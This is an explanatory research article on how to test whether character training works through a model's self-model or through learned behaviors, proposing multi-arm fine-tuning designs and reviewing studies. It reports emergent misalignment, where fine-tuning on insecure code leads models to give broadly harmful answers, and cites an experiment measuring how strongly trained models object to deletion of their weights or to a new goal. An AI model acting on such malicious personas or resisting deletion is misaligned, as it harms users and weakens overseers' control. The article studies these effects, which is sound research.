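# How to test whether character training works through a model's self-model or through the behaviors in its data

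## What character training is and two explanations of why it works

Character training is fine-tuning that aims to give an AI assistant lasting traits, values and a distinct manner. A developer may want the assistant to be curious, blunt or slow to flatter in every conversation, without being prompted to. Anthropic introduced character training with its Claude 3 models. In the textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert calls it the core method for shaping a model's personality and adds that, as of mid 2026, there was very little public research on it.

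Character training changes a model's behavior, but it is less clear how. A model that has become more candid may have learned to give candid replies in conversations that sufficiently resemble its training data. Or it may have learned a self-model, a representation of itself as a candid assistant, that shapes its behavior in new situations.

### How developers fine-tune a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of books, code and web pages. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers everything after that, and most of it is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on far less data chosen for a purpose.

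Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the replies a developer wants. It adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make those replies more probable. Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simple version that takes little compute, because it needs no separate model to score the replies.

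A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is an inexpensive way to do either. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + γBA in place of W, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, so even a small research group can train many versions of one model and compare them.

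In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell described Anthropic's version of character training. People write down the traits, and the model writes user queries related to those traits, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. *Open Character Training* (2025), a public pipeline, also starts with a written description of the character, called a constitution, and uses it to generate preference pairs and introspective text.

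### Three kinds of training data

A developer could train a trait, such as owning up to mistakes, with a demonstration in which the assistant shows that trait. For example, a user complains that the total in a budget is wrong, and the assistant replies, "You're right, I counted March twice. The correct total is 4,310."

In an identity statement, the model describes itself. For example, in a conversation where the assistant has made no mistake, a user asks what it is like to work with, and it replies, "I would sooner admit an error than defend it."

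Synthetic document training means training a model on generated articles or stories that describe the assistant from the outside and contain no chat. For example, a document might include the sentence, "Accountants who tried the assistant noticed that it reported its own mistakes before anyone else had found them."

Researchers have tried training data very different from plain demonstrations. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to instill five different self-conceptions in each of five open models. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant still picked up traits from characters it resembled.

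The three categories overlap. The statement "I would sooner admit an error than defend it" also demonstrates how to answer questions about oneself, and a story about an admirable assistant usually includes some admirable acts. An experimenter therefore has to take care to write data that conveys an identity without demonstrating behavior.

### Learned behaviors that spread by similarity

On the first explanation, the model learns the behaviors, tone and topics in its examples, and these spread to other prompts to the extent that those prompts resemble the training prompts inside the network. Each prompt produces a pattern of activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. If two prompts produce similar patterns, the network handles them in much the same way, so a weight change that alters the reply to one will tend to alter the reply to the other.

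The best evidence for this comes from an accident rather than from deliberate character training. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict which prompts would draw the harmful answers. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for trying out chatbots. They measured each Chatbot Arena prompt's distance from the center of the training prompts as one minus the cosine similarity of the activations. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 grade its replies for evilness from 0 to 100.

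Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 figure slightly overstates the relationship because Li and colleagues averaged scores in bins of up to 20 prompts and picked the network layer with the strongest correlation, but the trend holds over many layers.

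They also rewrote the datasets in another format without changing the content, turning bad medical advice into Python functions and insecure code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers on a standard set of questions fell by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply concluded from the data that it is malicious, changing the format should have had a smaller effect, though false advice inside a function may also be weaker evidence of malice.

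Li and colleagues argue most directly against the rival explanation by comparing fine-tuned models with models that were only given a system prompt telling them to be evil. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 in four fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. They conclude that the fine-tuning did not install a general evil persona. But the prompted models varied widely, including −0.66 for one and +0.69 for another, so a prompted persona can apparently have a gradient too, in either direction.

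### A revised view of what the model is

The second explanation is that character training changes the model's self-model, and the model then acts accordingly, even in situations unlike any training example. The self-model is whatever the model represents as true of itself, to the extent that this affects its outputs. The term does not imply anything about whether the model has experiences.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, give the fullest statement of a view of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to predict novels, speeches and forum threads well, a model must capture the people who speak in them, so a base model can write as a huge range of characters, or personas. The assistant that users talk to is one more character, which they call the Assistant. In their account, pretraining yields a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses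 about what the Assistant is like. Each later training example is evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted its reply. The context of a particular conversation then narrows the distribution further. On this view, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

Read strictly, this is Bayes's rule. For a hypothesis h about the Assistant, a prompt x and a training reply y,

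$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h).$$

Marks and colleagues think that the strict reading, on which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a probability distribution, goes somewhat too far. It is still useful for seeing what a dataset can and cannot teach. In the example of the wrong budget total, suppose a candid assistant and a servile one, which agrees with every complaint, would each concede the error with probability 0.6. A thousand such demonstrations would leave the odds between the two unchanged. They would be evidence only against an assistant that refuses to admit the error. To distinguish the candid assistant from the servile one, the developer needs examples in which the user is mistaken and the assistant politely stands by its figure.

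Much of the evidence for the model comes from surprising generalization. Training a language model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, which is called emergent misalignment. The model's explanation is that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training gives malicious personas more weight. Another language model, fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century. Training on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code, because complying with a request is not evidence of malice. This last result seems hard for the similarity explanation to account for, though a defender can reply that changing the training prompts also changed which prompts count as near them.

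The bird names and the code are still demonstrations of a sort, but Berglund and colleagues trained a model without demonstrating the behavior at all. They used many paraphrases of the sentence that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When later prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though no training example had contained a German reply. Generalization from demonstrated behavior cannot explain this. The result shows that a model can act on facts it has learned about a character, but not that the model took those facts to be about itself.

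Other evidence comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a feature (a recurring, interpretable pattern of activation) that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) has since reported that directions for personality traits, extracted from early pretraining checkpoints, still steer the finished assistant. So character training reuses representations formed during pretraining. This supports persona selection, but less than it seems to, because the similarity explanation is also compatible with reuse. If the relevant features already lie close together after pretraining, an update to one could also change its neighbors.

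*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests between two explanations of these kinds, which Nadaf calls "inference" and "accumulation". Nadaf had a model read the same responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was speaking, and Nadaf used it to find a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random set of equal size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

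This causal evidence is stronger than a correlation. But the removal also eliminated the narrow bad behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and Nadaf did not check whether the altered model could still portray a bad character on request. The intervention may therefore have blocked the model's ability to represent such characters at all. All the results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and its freely written answers did not show the contrast between insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material.

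### What the persona selection model leaves open

Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant may not account for everything an AI system does. They say that post-training can teach new capabilities, that models sometimes drop out of character, and that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona in all contexts. This last point makes the distance results much weaker evidence against a persona account. If a conversation that resembles the bad-advice data makes the bad adviser more probable, a persona account also predicts that the effect will weaken as conversations become less like that data.

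They also leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. At one extreme, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the underlying model has alien aims and only plays the Assistant. At the other extreme, the model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and only the characters it simulates have aims. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a router picks which persona to run, and its choices might serve a goal that no persona has.

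One of their experiments counts against the purest operating-system view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes about even odds.

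Another weakness of persona theory is how it explains odd behavior. AI assistants make mistakes no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or contradicting themselves twice over whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the underlying model tries to portray the Assistant and does it badly. They may be right, but if human-like behavior counts as the persona and odd behavior counts as a poor portrayal of it, observed behavior will seldom refute the theory. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical reply, calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. The two sides roughly agree that the theory is incomplete.

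### Why acting in character fits both explanations

Researchers usually test character training by talking to the model and checking whether it acts in character, and it generally does. Both explanations predict this, because the test conversations resemble the training conversations. A model would give candid replies in them whether it had learned to give such replies or to represent itself as candid.

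Fluent behavior can also accompany quite different internal changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that character fine-tuning can produce a convincing persona while hardly changing what the model internally treats as true. Emergent misalignment changed what the model treats as true broadly, well beyond the harmful domain in the training data. The *Open Character Training* method fell in between, with signs that the larger model had begun to take on a worldview.

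Even a test in new settings may not decide between the two explanations. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used a single setting for training, a talk with a counsellor. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the trained model still chose the trained belief over other equally positive or negative beliefs more often than chance, which is what a changed self-model should produce. But the shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size, as the similarity explanation predicts.

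The two explanations lead to different predictions about situations the training data don't cover. Suppose the model that learned to admit mistakes now works alone on a company's servers and finds that a script it wrote an hour ago deleted some records. Nobody has complained. If the training taught only replies to complaints, there is little reason to expect the model to report the loss, and the developer would need to add examples of this situation and every other one that matters. If the training changed the self-model, the result depends on which character the data favored. A candid assistant would report the loss, but a servile one may keep quiet until someone objects, even if it admits errors in chat just as well.

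*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that some interventions lowered the measured rate of harmful actions by AI agents without improving held-out auditing metrics, which left the problem harder to detect but not much smaller. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well improved alignment, even though they looked nothing like the evaluations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how the assistant should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized to different values, so the shared demonstrations cannot have determined which values each adopted. The documents may still have worked by describing behavior rather than by changing what the models represented about themselves.

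## Which models to train and what each explanation predicts

To find out which feature of the data caused a model to behave differently after character training, a researcher trains several versions of the same model on data that differ in one respect at a time. Each version is one arm of the experiment.

We can use the candid assistant as the example again. In the test, the assistant's own script has deleted records, and the held-out behavior is reporting the loss unasked, which the training data neither show nor describe. Let Y be the share of test runs in which the model reports the loss unasked.

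The researcher should choose this outcome and write down the expected result before training anything. Otherwise, they could explain almost any change afterwards as something a candid character would do. Marks and colleagues' rule is to ask what sort of character would give the training replies, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. By this rule, the candid assistant should report the deleted records.

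### The seven arms

In the full design, the researcher trains six models and also tests the original. Corin is a fictitious assistant from another company.

| Arm | Training data in the example | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | The model already behaved this way |
| Neutral | The same prompts, with replies that show no particular character | Any fine-tuning of this size and format would have the effect |
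| Demonstrations only | Replies in which the assistant owns up to mistakes | The effect depends on identity statements |
| Identity statements only | Replies in which the assistant describes itself as candid | The model needs to see the trait in action |
| Both | The demonstrations and the statements | The two kinds of data work independently |
| Other character | The same demonstrations and statements, attributed to Corin | The content has the same effect whomever it describes |
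| Opposite character | The same prompts, with evasive replies and self-descriptions | The topics of the conversations cause the effect |

The test needs a neutral arm because the untrained model is not a good enough baseline, as an experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows. GPT-4.1 originally chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16.3% of the time. After training on stories in which characters from elite universities argued for the future and those from other universities argued for the present, it chose the future charity 71.8% of the time. A neutral version, trained on stories that assigned the two positions to the universities at random, chose it 69.2% of the time, so only 2.6 points of the 55.5-point increase depended on who held which view. When the elite characters argued for the present instead, the model chose the future charity 44.8% of the time, 24.4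 points below the neutral arm. The universities did matter, but a researcher with only the first trained arm and the neutral one would have missed their effect.

Neutral replies can carry some character too. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, GPT-4o wrote seven replies to each everyday situation, one from each of six beliefs about the self and one that was emotionally neutral. Training on the neutral replies moved three models 14 to 24 points toward the belief that they are worthy. Reporting the untrained model's results as well therefore helps show how far the neutral training moved the outcome.

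All four arms need the same prompts in the same numbers. If the researcher simply combines the demonstrations and the statements, the combined arm gets twice as many examples as the arms with only one of them. To prevent this, the researcher fills the gaps with neutral text. The demonstrations-only arm also gets bland answers to the identity questions ("I can help with budgets, schedules and letters"), the statements-only arm also gets bland replies to the complaints ("The total is 4,310"), and the neutral arm gets both sets of bland text.

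Research on warmth offers a good precedent for the opposite arm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer, and the models made more factual errors. They then trained two of the models on the same conversations with the same settings but with cold replies, and reliability mostly held up or improved. So neither the conversations nor the fine-tuning procedure can explain the errors. The cold arm does not show whether the warm models had learned to represent themselves as warm or had only picked up a warm tone, because either change would come from training on the warm replies.

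In the other-character arm, the researcher still tests the default assistant, not Corin. The material about Corin should keep the format of the original, because a model may learn more from text it produces as its own reply than from text it sees as a report. *Story Imprinting* found that the assistant picks up traits more readily from characters who resemble it, and Corin is also a helpful AI. If some of Corin's candor carries over to the assistant, the difference between the arms will understate the effect of attribution. A small difference would therefore be hard to interpret, though a clear one would still be good evidence that attribution matters.

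### Four contrasts between the arms

The simplest contrast is the training effect,

$$Y(\text{trained}) - Y(\text{neutral}),$$

where "trained" can be any arm whose data present the assistant as candid. It measures what the character adds to fine-tuning as such.

The attribution effect compares the same material about the assistant and about Corin:

$$Y(\text{self-attributed}) - Y(\text{other-attributed}).$$

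The interaction concerns how the two kinds of data combine:

$$[Y(\text{both}) - Y(\text{demonstrations})] - [Y(\text{statements}) - Y(\text{neutral})].$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding identity statements to demonstrations, and the second is the effect of the statements without demonstrations. In the example, either a servile or a candid assistant would concede an error to a user who complains. If the statements establish which of the two the model is, the demonstrations may also affect what it does when nobody has complained, which would make the interaction positive.

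A negative interaction does not count against a self-model. If the demonstrations alone produce the full effect, adding the statements cannot increase it. Rates close to 0% or 100% can also distort the interaction.

A positive interaction does not by itself show that training worked through the model's self-model. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran all four arms that the formula needs, using documents about a fictitious character in place of identity statements. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The demonstrations showed only the way of explaining science. Neither dataset alone led the model to discourage friendships, but training on both in sequence did. Across three characters and two models, the behavior missing from the demonstrations appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, and nearly all of that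 effect came from the interaction. Because the documents described Ducky and not the model, the model may have come to represent itself as Ducky, or it may have learned that the two behaviors go together in anyone.

In another useful control, Hahm and colleagues followed the same documents with demonstrations of similar behaviors that the documents did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of the character's interest in quantum mechanics. The undemonstrated behavior then appeared in at most 10% of replies, so a second round of fine-tuning was not enough by itself to produce it.

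The last contrast, specificity, compares outcomes as well as arms. Let ΔY be the change in a rate from the neutral arm to the trained one. With K comparison outcomes,

$$S = \Delta Y_{\text{predicted}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta Y_k.$$

For the candid assistant, the comparison outcomes might be patience with a repeated question, generosity in dividing a reward, and thrift with a user's money. These should be about as admirable as candor but no more likely in a candid character than in any other. If the comparison behaviors were nasty, a model that had become nicer in general would get a high score. *Training language models on first-person reactions* avoids this problem in one of its analyses by comparing each negative belief only with other negative beliefs.

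*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* shows how to measure specificity without separate control characters. Each of its five identities has a matching outcome. For example, a model trained to identify with its weights should object most to their deletion, and one trained to identify with its goal should object most to being given a new goal. Each identity therefore serves as a comparison for the other four. The study used the untrained models as its baseline and had no neutral arm, but any effect of fine-tuning that is equal across all five outcomes would cancel out of S.

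### What four accounts predict

Training might teach a model behaviors, tone and topics, or it might teach the model a character. Each explanation covers more than one possibility, so it helps to separate four accounts.

The first explanation is that the model learned wording, so its behavior changes only where a test resembles the training text. The second is that training caused a valence shift, a general move toward positive or negative answers. The third is that the model learned something about character in general, that people who admit small errors also report large ones, and can apply this to anyone it writes as. The fourth is that the model learned that it is candid.

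*Training language models on first-person reactions* distinguishes three accounts. The first two, "association" and "register", roughly match the first two explanations here. The third, that the model acquires the belief itself, covers the remaining two explanations, because a model could acquire a belief as a fact about itself or as a pattern it applies to everyone.

The third account can explain how an abstract trait carries over from fiction to conversation without the model representing anything new about itself. *Story Imprinting* describes its own results as pattern matching on the network's internal states, which is the similarity explanation applied to characters. If helpful characters in the stories answer an insult with subtly harmful advice, the assistant will do the same in a chat to the extent that its internal state just after an insult resembles its state at that point in the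 stories.

The table shows the pattern of results that each account predicts if it is the complete explanation. These predictions also depend on the held-out behavior being absent from the training data and on the self-attributed and other-attributed arms having the same format.

| Account | Training effect on the held-out behavior | Specificity | Attribution effect | Opposite arm, relative to neutral | Interaction |
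|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned wording | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | No consistent change | Near zero |
| Valence shift | Positive | Near zero | Near zero | All admirable behaviors fall | Near zero |
| Knowledge of a character in general | Positive | Positive | Near zero | Candor falls most | May be positive |
| Self-model | Positive | Positive | Positive | Candor falls most | May be positive |

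The training effect distinguishes learned wording from each of the other accounts. Specificity distinguishes a valence shift from both general knowledge of a character and a self-model. Only the attribution effect distinguishes general knowledge of a character from a self-model, so the other-character arm matters most for testing whether a self-model is involved.

Real models may well do several of these things at once. Suppose that training a model on its own replies also makes its tone more pleasant than training it on Corin's does. All admirable behaviors will then increase more in the self-attributed arm, and the attribution effect will be positive even if the self-model hasn't changed. The researcher can correct for this by calculating specificity in each arm and taking the difference, S(self-attributed) − S(other-attributed).

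A further test is to ask each arm what Corin would do, as well as what the model itself would do. With subscripts for whose behavior the question concerns, the contrast is

$$[Y_{\text{self}} - Y_{\text{Corin}}]_{\text{self-attributed}} - [Y_{\text{self}} - Y_{\text{Corin}}]_{\text{other-attributed}}.$$

A positive value means the trait followed whichever character the data described. General knowledge that applies equally to everyone would give a value near zero.

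One check needs no extra training. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined a model that other researchers had trained toward a Hitler persona. The model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. If it had only acquired a view of itself, it should not have called the user Hitler. It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in almost any context, which is much closer to learning a behavior from the data than to learning a self-model.

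### Manipulating the data and manipulating the self-model

In all these designs, the experimenter directly changes only the data, not the self-model. Statisticians would call the self-model a mediator, a variable through which a treatment may affect an outcome. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) explains why it matters whether an experimenter changes the mediator directly.

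Let T be 1 for the candid data and 0 for the neutral data, let M(T) be the self-model that results, and let Y(T, M) be the behavior that follows from both. The experiment measures the total effect,

$$Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

The part that runs through the self-model is

$$Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)).$$

The last term describes a model that was trained on the candid data but has the self-model of the neutral arm. No training run produces such a model. Imai and colleagues show that randomizing the treatment cannot identify this part of the effect without further assumptions. When the mediator and the outcome each have two possible values, an experiment that randomizes only the treatment cannot even determine whether the mediated effect is positive or negative, even when the researcher can observe the mediator. Here the mediator is the language model's self-model, and it is not clear how to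 observe that.

Manipulating the self-model directly can show whether training works through it only if the manipulation affects behavior through the self-model alone. Identity statements do not meet this condition. A sentence about being candid may change the self-model, but it also introduces new words, new topics and an approving tone. Fine-tuning shares this problem with interventions in human psychology, which Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once.

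Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, describe their work as directly manipulating self-modeling, but they again did this by changing the training data. They gave models 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and trained them to pick their own. Another arm used the same format with random labels. This controls well for the format and the text, but correct labels also teach a model to notice differences in style, while random labels teach it to guess. Tagade and colleagues say that their intervention can be effective whether or not the task involves genuine self-knowledge. That is reasonable for a defense against misalignment, but it leaves open whether the training changed the self-model.

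Researchers can also target the mediator more directly by altering a network's activations. They then have to show that those activations represent the model itself and that altering them changes nothing else. Nadaf's intervention shows how hard the second condition is to meet, because it also removed the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

These experiments test for a self-model by eliminating other explanations. High specificity would show that a valence shift can't be the whole explanation, and a clear attribution effect in matched formats would show the same for general knowledge of a character. A self-model would then be the best remaining candidate, though an explanation nobody has proposed could produce the same pattern.

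### A design with three or four arms

A researcher who can train only three models should choose the neutral arm, the arm with both demonstrations and statements, and the arm that attributes the same material to Corin. The untrained model doesn't count toward the three, and measuring four or five outcomes instead of one adds only test time. This is enough to calculate the training effect, specificity and the attribution effect, which together distinguish every pair of accounts in the table.

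A researcher cannot tell from the combined arm alone whether the demonstrations or the identity statements caused the effect. If a developer wants to know whether identity statements are worth writing, the fourth arm should be trained on demonstrations only. The difference between that arm and the combined one is what the statements add. Without a statements-only arm, though, the researcher cannot tell whether the statements have an effect on their own or change what the model learns from the demonstrations.

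The opposite character is a better fourth arm when the model already does the right thing nearly every time. If the untrained assistant reports 97% of deleted records, training it to be candid can hardly raise the rate, but training it to be evasive could lower it a lot. A drop would show that the character in the data can affect the behavior. To test whether the drop depends on the data being about the model itself, the researcher would also need a fifth arm that attributes the evasive material to Corin.

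## Keeping the content fixed and changing whose behavior it is

The arm that attributes the material to Corin is useful only if it differs from the self-attributed arm in attribution alone. If a researcher has a language model write new stories about Corin, the stories will differ from the assistant's own replies in vocabulary, length and probably candor, and any of these could explain a difference between the trained models. A matched-content control reuses the same sentences about the same situations and changes only the framing that attributes them to the assistant or to Corin.

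### How to match two arms

Fine-tuning on conversations usually computes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the tokens of the reply. For a reply of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, that follows a context c, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{P(y_i \mid c, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}.$$

The researcher keeps every reply and every situation the same and changes only the part of c that identifies whose reply it is. For the candid assistant, the model in both arms might be trained to complete the log of a conversation about a budget. The missing line is "You're right, I counted March twice" in both arms, but the log is headed "Your conversation" in one and "Corin's conversation" in the other. Both arms train on the same reply tokens, in the same order and for the same number of steps.

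The two models may still learn different amounts. If the model already gives candid replies from Corin a high probability, training will have little to change. So the researcher should measure the loss on held-out conversations before and after training. If it fell further in one arm, they can compare checkpoints from the two arms where the loss had fallen equally. A large gap in the starting losses is harder to correct, because it means that one frame made the same replies less probable, so it is better to pick another name or rewrite the frame.

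### Training ten models on immediate reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's first thoughts, what they notice, how they cope and how they explain events. If a language model picks up the belief from examples of first thoughts, then what it notices, how it copes and how it explains events should change too.

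Wu and colleagues started with 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, adapted from cases a psychiatrist remembered. They combined these with ten questions such as "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. GPT-4o answered each prompt six times, each time as someone with a different belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then trained a separate adapter for each belief in each of ten open models, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

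The test was a questionnaire of 96 items, with 12 at each of eight levels of Beck's model. Each item has a situation, a question and six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the language model's choice, so the model generates no text. Nine clinicians who had not seen the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

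Three of the eight levels overlapped with the training questions, so the analysis used the other five: statements of core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. At these levels, the share of items on which a model chose the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, an increase of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points depending on the model. The share rose at every level in every model, but the trained models still chose some other belief on most items.

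Training usually raised choices of the trained belief the most. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two more than any other pair of negative beliefs.

### Simpler explanations of the spread

Wu and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning alone could have caused the shift. In three models, they trained adapters on emotionally neutral replies to the same prompts. In all 18 combinations of belief and random seed, the belief adapter chose its own belief more often than the neutral adapter did. Training on neutral replies alone raised "worthy" considerably, but the worthy adapters still exceeded the neutral ones by 5.0 to 16.7 points.

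This comparison must be made separately for each belief. Each item allows one choice out of six, so any increases neutral training causes for some beliefs are offset by equal decreases for others. The average shift over all six beliefs is therefore the same with or without a neutral arm, and would hide the drift toward "worthy".

Overlap between the training text and the questionnaire explained little. None of the 576 questionnaire replies appeared word for word in the training data, and 1.7% shared a five-word sequence with it. Similarity mattered somewhat. The third of items whose correct replies most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, while the least similar third shifted by 15. But removing the most similar items in six models changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points.

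A model might also have inferred the belief from a few sentences that nearly state it. To check this, the researchers had two language models rate how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence, then trained on either the easier or the harder half. The harder half produced a smaller shift (17.4 points against 21.7), but its effect on the trained level was proportionally smaller too. This check is weaker than the others because the harder sentences still contained some clues.

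The last check was for a valence shift. The researchers predicted how the replies' probabilities would change in a model left out of the analysis. Whether a reply was positive or negative explained 30% of the variance on its own. Adding whether it expressed the trained belief raised this to 40%, and the trained belief had about twice the weight of valence. So a valence shift accounted for only part of the change. The effect of the trained belief remained after controlling for similarity in meaning to the training text, although its confidence interval was wide (0.25 to 0.78). When the researchers instead put the belief in a prompt as a persona description, the same control almost eliminated the effect.

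### The same sentences as someone else's thoughts

These checks don't show whether the model learned something about itself. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on the same sentences in four frames: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record (a diary used in therapy), and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, toward the trained belief at the five untrained levels.

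| Frame | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned roughly the same amount from each frame. In Llama-3.1-8B, the held-out loss fell by between 1.50 and 1.70 in all four frames. In Qwen3-8B, the worksheet had the best loss and the smallest spread, so poor learning can't explain the small spread.

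The attribution effect is the difference between the scores for the model's own replies and for Sam's thoughts. Calculated before rounding, it was 5.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, about a quarter of the 22.0-point spread. In the other two models it was 3.6 and 3.5 points, a little under a fifth of the spread. The remaining three-quarters or more of the spread appeared even when the thoughts were Sam's.

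Even the quarter is uncertain, because the thought record was also the model's own. If we use it as the self-attributed arm and compare it with Sam's thoughts, the attribution effect becomes negative, at −2.7, −2.8 and −3.5 points. Changing the format while keeping the thoughts the model's own made more difference (8.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B) than changing whose thoughts they were. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage of the model's own replies to the model producing them as replies, not to the first person. A diary of Sam's would have helped, because it could be compared directly with the model's own diary.

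Their interaction test is less affected by differences in format. They rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam and compared the answers with the model's answers about itself. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam more, and models trained on their own replies changed their judgements of themselves more. This is the previous section's contrast between self and Corin, with Sam in place of Corin. The contrast was 3.8, 2.3 and 3.4 points, and a format that weakens every answer equally cannot produce it.

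The interaction is the sum of two preferences, one for the self after training on the model's own replies and one for Sam after training on Sam's. If they are equally large, each is only 1 to 2 points. Within any one frame, judgements about the model, Sam and Jordan, who did not appear in the training data, never differed by more than 2.4 points. So most of what the models learned applied to people in general. A changed self-model might also affect judgements of others, but knowledge of a character in general is the simpler explanation for this shared effect.

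During training, the system prompt gave the model the role of an ordinary person talking to a counselor, so even the replies that counted as its "own" belonged to that role and not to the default assistant.

### Whether the models acquired a belief at all

Another result from Wu and colleagues casts doubt on what the questionnaire measures. They scored each reply again after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted that score from its score in the questionnaire. With this correction, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points, and the trained belief's share among beliefs of the same valence fell to 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. Most of the change therefore came from training making a certain kind of sentence more probable after almost any prompt, regardless of the situation or question.

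We would expect that if the model had learned wording. But the subtraction may also remove part of a real belief, since someone who believes they are incapable might well mention it when asked to say anything at all. The questionnaire alone can't distinguish learned wording from a real belief, because every answer option is a sentence that someone with one of the six beliefs would say.

Tests with different answers are more informative. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They predicted in advance that the incapable models would choose it more often than the capable ones, and they did in all five sets of trained models, by 6.8 to 15.8 points. The two versions had similar knowledge, since their accuracy without the extra option differed by no more than 2.2 points. On questions that both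 had answered correctly, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In one run of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the probabilities were 9.8% and 3.1%.

The training text does not seem to have taught this directly. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 incapable replies and in 5 of the worthless ones, yet the worthless models showed a smaller effect. But three of the 173 situations involved being tested or not knowing something, so the behavior was not completely held out.

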